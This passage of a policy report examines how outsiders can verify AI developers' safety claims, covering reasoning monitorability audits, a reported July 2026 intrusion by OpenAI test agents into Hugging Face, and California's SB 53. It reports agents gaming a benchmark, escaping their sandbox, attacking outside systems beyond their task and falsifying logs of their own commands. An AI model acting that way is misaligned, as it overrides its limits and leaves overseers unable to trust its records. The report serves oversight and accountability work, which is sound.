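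Whether such weak pressure could matter depends on how much training OpenAI did, which the company treats as a commercial secret. OpenAI answered his other important questions by adding information to its post. On several other points, it said there was no problem but did not publish the evidence. He wrote that the post would not convince readers at all if they assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure them.

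This was a much better check than outsiders usually get, but it depended on OpenAI first finding the lapse and then choosing to ask for the check.

### How an outsider could check the statement

If a developer states that it did not grade a model's reasoning, an ordinary customer can do almost nothing to check this, because customers usually can't see the full reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test sets that OpenAI uses to measure how informative a model's reasoning is. Outsiders can run these tests on models whose full reasoning they can see.

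With access to the raw reasoning, an examiner could do more. Davies and Bearman recommend three kinds of test:

1. Put a hint in the question that changes the model's answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it.
2. Alter or remove part of the reasoning, and see whether the answer gets worse. If it doesn't, the model was not really using that part.
3. Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

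They would have developers report the results from before and after the later stages of training. A sharp drop would be a reason to ask what happened in between. But neither a drop nor a steady score would establish whether the developer had graded the reasoning, as the example of the power-seeking model shows.

An auditor can find direct evidence in the training records, which show what the graders received. Redwood suggests that reading 100 random samples would probably have exposed the error that affected 8% of Anthropic's episodes. At that rate, 36 samples give a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode. The same chance requires about 200 samples at OpenAI's 1.5% rate, and about 30,000 for an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, which is too many for a person to read.

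A program can handle that many. Redwood proposes one that takes a training episode, changes only the reasoning and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than its normal variation, the grader must have seen the reasoning. Redwood guesses that it would have taken one person at Anthropic about two weeks to set up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks.

Both checks need audit access to the training system, and the auditor must know that the sample was drawn from all of the training. There are precedents for part of this. METR has examined several companies' internal models, including their raw reasoning, under agreed terms. Anthropic has said that it would generally seek to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture when it is highly relevant to risk, though it worries about leaks. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies,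 or independent verification organisations, to use deeper access to repeat their comparison of the developers.

A bare "no" would be a poor disclosure even from an honest company, because OpenAI could have given that answer in good faith before it scanned its records. A more useful disclosure would state the share of episodes in which a grader saw the reasoning, how the developer searched for errors, and which parts of training the search covered, so that an auditor could repeat the search.

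It should also cover the training of earlier models. Developers sometimes train a new model on the outputs of an old one, and the new model may pick up the old one's habit of leaving things out. Grading only the final answers can also affect the reasoning, because a model that learns to sound harmless in its answers may start to sound harmless in its reasoning too. Redwood's reviewer thinks either of these could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI. A model's reasoning could therefore be misleading even if its developer truthfully states that no grader ever saw that reasoning.

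## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Outsiders can query released models but not models that only their developers use, and they may not know those models exist. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

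In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI has never released. Outsiders know about the attack from three sources: Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's own account, and a report by three investigators whom OpenAI invited.

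### From the first alerts to the August reports

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to test the models' full ability. The table is based on OpenAI's August technical report.

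| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another on an internal server, and some reach the internet | An OpenAI team that noticed some of this |
| 26 June to 5 July | Agents take administrator control of the server and overload it | OpenAI staff, after alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know who the attacker was |
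| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely source | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents controlled the server. Staff closed that route and resumed the tests two days later, and on 8 July agents began to exploit another flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents' messages to one another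 mattered.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how much a victim can learn without the attacker's help. The company used logs of more than 17,000 actions to work out how the attacker had entered, which credentials it had taken and how it had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company also concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack.

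Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the attack came from a research model whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off for a test. Statistical tests that identify the model behind an API would not have helped either, because they need a reference sample from the model and nobody outside OpenAI had one.

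Earlier signs would have been even harder to interpret. On 13 and 26 May, OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face login tokens that were already exposed on the internet. On Hugging Face's servers, a request with a valid token looks much like one from the token's owner.

The two companies identified the source by combining their records. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its systems that was unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Hugging Face therefore had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, but it came from network records rather than the model's behaviour.

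Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its logs, as any outside investigator would. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

### What only OpenAI's records could show

OpenAI's records showed which two models were involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part than the other, a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The records also showed the events of May and June, and a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems that no outsider would have noticed.

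Outsiders could not check OpenAI's description of the research model, and that description changed. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI added that it was an internal prototype that the company had never intended to release. Both descriptions may have been honest, but they would lead a reader to different conclusions about OpenAI's next product. In the first account, OpenAI also credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

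### What the invited investigators added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them:

- the contents of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files
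- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their private reasoning
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material

METR accepted no other payment. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Their most useful finding is why the attack happened. In ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The benchmark's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found one that worked for every task.

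The agents did not use it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, but the agents spent days on ways to fool one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's July account had described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face probably could not have told from its logs which account was right, since an agent might search the same datasets for either reason.

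The transcripts also contained evidence that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had falsified the record to show a different command from the one the computer ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but even the developer's own logs may be unreliable if the agents under investigation can alter them.

### The limits of six days' access

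OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the transcripts were produced. The agreement excluded the message boards of May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. METR thinks one of them, the filter for cyber misuse, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside its remit.

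The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Before the investigation began, METR had proposed that independent examiners trace such behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation might take weeks or months. How the behaviour arose matters to customers because OpenAI reported that it had trained the research agents while the unintended message board was available. If training rewarded agents for using the board, the habit could appear in other models trained in the same way. The investigators also could not examine whether the research model might influence OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

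METR depended on OpenAI for all its data. On its first visit, it received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided many more. METR checked the larger set by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This was a sensible test, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. OpenAI also collected the messages after agents had regained administrator control of the server, so METR could not completely rule out that agents had edited them.

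The three investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, reading them all would take one person about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

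OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgment calls.

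A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted OpenAI to offer the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates plane crashes, or the law to require it after serious incidents. The criticism is fair about the choice of questions. But OpenAI let the investigators return twice when they found gaps, and the investigators published findings that embarrassed the company. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and another company could have refused.

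### Incidents that took longer to come out

Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, so people were already asking who was responsible before OpenAI knew. The public waited only five days for the answer. Other incidents took longer to become public.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of this on 10 September, 84 days later. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim nine days after the intrusion began that its agents were probably involved. These delays are not a fair measure of OpenAI's honesty, because a company can't report something it has not yet discovered. To judge the Medicare delay, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI's staff first learned of the access, and that date is in the company's records. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI mentioned "a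 few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations" but did not name the services.

Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred in a May test of its Gemini models, but only after a press report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August. A victim may overlook an unfinished application because people often abandon online forms.

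Nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar incidents remain unreported. The known cases are those in which a victim noticed, a journalist found out or the company disclosed it, and they may differ from the unreported ones. A rise in reports could mean that agents are causing more incidents or that companies are looking harder for them.

The US government is considering mandatory incident reports, which some state laws, such as California's SB 53, already require in certain cases. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the visa applications as an example of why. He heads a task force on AI that President Trump set up on 4 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that one of the task force's committees will develop ways for companies to notify the government of breaches and other problems.

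### How much AI research AI does

The victim of an intrusion may notice it, but outsiders can't tell when a company uses AI to build its next AI model. Governments want to know about this because AI that does much of the research could speed up progress until safety rules can't keep up.

Outsiders can test some of the relevant skills. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives the code and data from a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. But a model's ability to reproduce research doesn't show how much it contributes to its developer's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research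 centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

Anthropic made one such release on 17 September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was below 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

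To reproduce the index, an outsider would need a list of the work Anthropic did each month, with enough detail to judge who led it, and only Anthropic has that list. The outsider would also have to weight the tasks the same way the index does, because the weighting can change the result a great deal. For example, if Claude led 26 tasks that took a day each and people led 74 that took four days each, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the working days.

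The ratings could also be wrong. If the rating model wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, and made no other errors, a true share of about 18% would appear as 26%. The February figure gives some reassurance, because if the same rater had made that error as often then, the index would have been at least 10%, and it was below 1%. But borderline cases probably become more common as people and Claude share more of the work, so the error rate could have risen since. The large increase is therefore more believable than the exact level.

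An outside review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

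An auditor with access to Anthropic's work logs could check the index more directly by drawing tasks at random and having people rate them without seeing the model's ratings. With 300 tasks, the estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, enough to confirm or refute a figure of 26%.

### The October proposal for compulsory reports

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 26 October, describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving the federal government a closer view of that work while Clayton's task force considers what to recommend.

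Americans for Responsible Innovation had set out a detailed version of the idea in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Covered companies would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government. The reports would centre on figures that an auditor can check, and describe how far people still oversee automated research. Companies would have to report any material change within four business days.

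Under such a duty, a company could no longer decide when to disclose. Anthropic chose when to publish its index, and its rivals do not have to publish one. Quarterly reports would have given the government at least one figure between the February and August values, while the share was still rising, as well as figures from other companies. They might not have revealed the Hugging Face attack, because a company can automate little of its research and still lose control of its agents in a test.

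Companies can object that detailed reports of what they have automated would show rivals how they work. OpenAI's deletions from the METR report suggest how seriously they take this. Filing the reports confidentially meets this objection if the government can keep them secure, but the public must then rely on officials to read them properly and act on them. The government could publish industry totals instead, but if a total covered only two companies, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Even with five or six companies, a sudden jump might be easy to trace to one of them.

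A law of this kind has to specify which companies it covers. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of a "frontier" model would burden relatively harmless models. A narrow definition could miss a company whose released models are modest but whose internal research is highly automated. The legal test would work better if it covered the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells.

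The law must also define automated research, which is harder. If companies had to report the share of work that AI leads, they could lower the figure by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Counts would leave less room for interpretation. A company could report how many experiments AI systems started without a person's approval, how much computing power those experiments used, and how much AI-written code nobody reviewed. Companies could still manipulate these numbers, but an auditor could compare them with the logs.

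Government staff or auditors with a permanent right of access would have to make that comparison. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by US Rep. Whitesides, would give part of the task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. CAISI would track how far AI systems can research and develop new models on their own. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, partly to improve the government's understanding of automated research. The METR investigators used about $400,000 of computing in six days to examine a single incident, so checking several companies every quarter could take up a noticeable part of that budget.

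## What California's SB 53 makes developers publish

California already requires a little of what the October proposal asks for. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, while AB 2013, California's other disclosure law, deals with training data.

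California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act does not cover biased or mediocre answers.

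The Act covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

### Who learns what, and when

| Duty | Could outsiders learn this by testing? | Who receives it | Deadline | What the developer may leave out |
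|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | No | The public | Changes within 30 days | Trade secrets and security matters, with reasons |
| Release report (all; risk results from large developers only) | The basic facts, but not the company's risk assessments | The public | At or before release | The same |
| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | No | California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | No redaction clause, but it is only a summary |
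| Incident report (all) | Rarely, though a victim may notice | OES | 15 days after discovery | No redaction clause, but a "short and plain" account is enough |
| Whistleblower protection (all) | No | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people in the company | None | Does not apply |

A release report includes basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Customers could learn most of these from the product. The other disclosures concern properties outsiders can't observe, because two companies could sell identical models even if only one had assessed the risks carefully.

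A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Act doesn't give anyone a right to inspect that version, though the state might obtain it in a lawsuit.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

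A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is fair to honest companies, but the state must therefore find out what the company knew as well as what was true.

### OpenAI's framework against the Act's ten points

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework. The Act lists ten subjects the framework has to cover but leaves the content to the company. OpenAI published its framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026.

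| Subject the Act lists | What OpenAI's framework contains |
|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards | Names several standards that inform its approach |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
| 3. Safeguards | "Appropriate" measures, with no list of which safeguards each tier requires |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | A review before release, and approval for internal use "where applicable" |
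| 5. Outside assessors | OpenAI "may" consult them |
| 6. Updates | A review at least once a year, and general triggers for updating a model's report |
| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, access controls, monitoring and staff screening |
| 8. Response to incidents | An outline of a separate response plan |
| 9. Internal governance | The companies, advisory group and boards responsible |
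| 10. Risks from internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases" |

OpenAI addresses every subject the Act lists, which may be enough to comply, because the Act only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one. But much of the wording leaves OpenAI free to decide later what it will do. For example, OpenAI says it may consult outside experts, which doesn't commit it to consulting any.

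The last row is the weakest. OpenAI applies its risk process to internal models in some cases, where they might get around oversight, but doesn't explain how it chooses them. Two months after OpenAI published the framework, an internal research model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also states in its table of security measures that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that outgoing connections are limited. The July agents escaped from such a sandbox. The statement could still be true, since a sandbox can fail, but a reader in May couldn't judge how well the sandbox worked.

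### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI may not have followed this framework in its later model reports. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that OpenAI had given no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

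OpenAI had assessed these models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Readers can guess the missing cybersecurity tier from that rating, because both documents reserve their top level for models that can carry out advanced attacks on their own. The Midas Project argues that readers can't do the same for loss of control, since the older document doesn't cover it.

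Readers had good reason to want to know that tier, because OpenAI had reported a substantial drop in how well monitors could read Astra's reasoning. In the new framework, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning.

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. The Act requires developers to summarise in a release report the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, and the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers and didn't publish them, it probably violated this duty. If it never assessed loss of control, it may have broken its own framework. But OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so it could argue that it assessed the risk in another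 way. Outsiders can't tell from the system card which happened.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model to which OpenAI had not applied certain extra safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the group's reading of the Preparedness Framework wrong but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability.

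Customers could partly check that belief by giving the model long tasks, but they could not check what OpenAI had meant when it wrote the rule. The Act punishes companies for breaking their own promises, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Requiring a minimum level of detail would remove some of the advantage of being vague. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

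### Reports on models that nobody outside can use

A company doesn't have to publish a release report while it uses a model only internally. The report is due when the company makes the model available to others, and giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

The internal-use summaries are supposed to fill this gap. A large developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that it considers reasonable and tells OES about. The word "any" means that a company with no new assessment might have nothing to send, although its framework must describe how it assesses these risks.

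A quarterly schedule is also slow compared with how quickly a test can go wrong. Suppose OpenAI had filed a summary on 30 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began less than two weeks later, and the next summary would not have been due until the end of September. Such summaries may help officials follow slow changes, such as AI's growing role in research, but an emergency needs a separate incident report.

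### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count as an incident

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
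- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or suffered a physical injury in the attack, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The last kind of incident, deception of the developer, comes closest, because some of the agents had falsified records of their own commands. The Act excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. It is less clear whether small experiments in falsifying logs show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that thinks they don't can decide not to report the case, and the state may never hear about it.

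OpenAI asked for a broader law a few weeks after the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that companies be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. Monitoring alone wouldn't inform the public, so the amendment would also need to add such conduct to the list of reportable incidents.

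A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

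In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (even if nobody is hurt), and 15 days for some other harms. The Code might therefore have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although it is unclear how it would treat a research model that the company never offered to customers.

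A shorter reporting deadline helps only if the reporting period begins. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident, and outsiders usually don't know that date, as in the Medicare case.

### What an employee could reveal

An employee may know when the company discovered an incident or whether it carried out a promised assessment. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose such facts. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe, even if mistakenly, that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

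SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. It applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains agents but has no such responsibility must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

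If the company punishes a protected employee, she can sue. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and may recover her legal fees if she wins.

Large developers must also offer a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except that a report accusing an officer or director of wrongdoing need not go to that person.

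These whistleblower rules are valuable because they don't depend on the company's own account. In the dispute over Astra, someone on OpenAI's safety staff would know whether anyone had assessed loss of control, and could tell the Attorney General. But the rules help only if somebody notices a problem and is willing to report it. OpenAI's staff didn't stop the test after the alert of 27 June, so perhaps nobody thought there was anything to disclose.

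### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

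The state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). SB 53 allows a penalty 400 times as large, but it mainly makes companies describe their precautions and keep their promises. That makes it hard to use against a company whose weak precautions still fitted a loosely worded framework. The older laws let the state challenge the conduct itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

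Bonta also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, and he needs the company's records to prove it. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but his office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions, so the full scope of the problem is unknown (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

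If Attorney General Bonta's complaint is accurate, he still lacked a clear picture of the risks inside OpenAI after eleven months of SB 53. He may not even have seen the summaries OpenAI was required to send OES. The Act allows OES to pass incident reports to other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and OES must restrict access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

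### Telling a regulator instead of the public

OES must keep these reports confidential because the Legislature found, in the Act, that they could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. If a company told the public that its model could disable a certain monitoring tool, for example, attackers would learn about the weakness too.

Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, makes a more general case for confidential disclosure, which she calls qualified transparency and traces to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Like Cofone and Strandburg, she accepts that companies have some good reasons for secrecy but can also use it to hide harm. Under this approach, a trusted expert body would get full access but be bound to confidentiality, so companies would lose their best excuse for withholding information from everybody.

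Söderlund argues that this works only if the body has technical, social and legal expertise, judges impartially and can enforce its decisions. She thinks the EU's AI Act provides for these conditions but expects difficulties in practice. The Act relies heavily on companies to assess their own high-risk systems, national authorities have a lot to supervise, and even an expert with full access may not understand how a complex model produces its answers.

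SB 53 falls well short of full access. OES receives summaries and incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to examine a model or demand the assessment behind a summary. Ziosi describes the Act as a "trust but verify" approach that lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but the text relies more on trust than on verification. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California Assembly committee, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety rules. The final Act only requires companies to explain their approach to using outside assessors.

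European officials should receive more detail, because companies that sign the EU Code send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each covered model, even if they publish only a summary. OpenAI uses the same 20-page document as its public summary for the Code and as its entire framework in California, so California's officials are entitled to no more on this subject than the public can read on OpenAI's website.

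The main objection to confidential disclosure is that the public can't check the regulator. If OES received an alarming summary and took no action, nobody outside would know. From 2027, OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether there were none, companies failed to report them, or OES accepted a company's view that an incident didn't qualify. The report also doesn't have to cover internal-use summaries.

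Officials could answer part of this objection without revealing any company's secrets. OES could publish how many summaries it expected, how many arrived late and how often it asked for more information. An independent reviewer, such as a legislative auditor, could read a random sample of the files and report whether staff had followed up on serious findings. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but would no longer depend on OES to judge its own work.

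### A threshold that outsiders cannot measure

All these duties depend on how much computing a company used to train its model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra requirements (DLA Piper, 2025).

A common approximation for training compute is:

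C ≈ 6ND

Here, C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is more than five times the EU threshold but a little over half of California's.

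An outsider who doesn't know N or D has to estimate them. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure is between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶. This range is above the EU threshold, so the outsider can be fairly confident that the EU's extra rules apply. But California's threshold is inside the range. If the range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and errors in either direction are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 18% chance that the model is above California's threshold.

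The formula also leaves out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the Act counts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores. If the developer in this example used more than 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations for these later stages, the total would exceed the threshold, even though N and D for the original training run would be the same.

The research institute Epoch AI maintains a public database of such estimates. It uses the formula above when it can find the sizes of a model and its training data. Otherwise, it can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved in practice. For example, if a company ran 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but averaged 40% of that, the total would be about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If an outsider knew the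 other figures but could only place the number of chips between 10,000 and 50,000, the estimate would run from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶, a range that again includes California's threshold.

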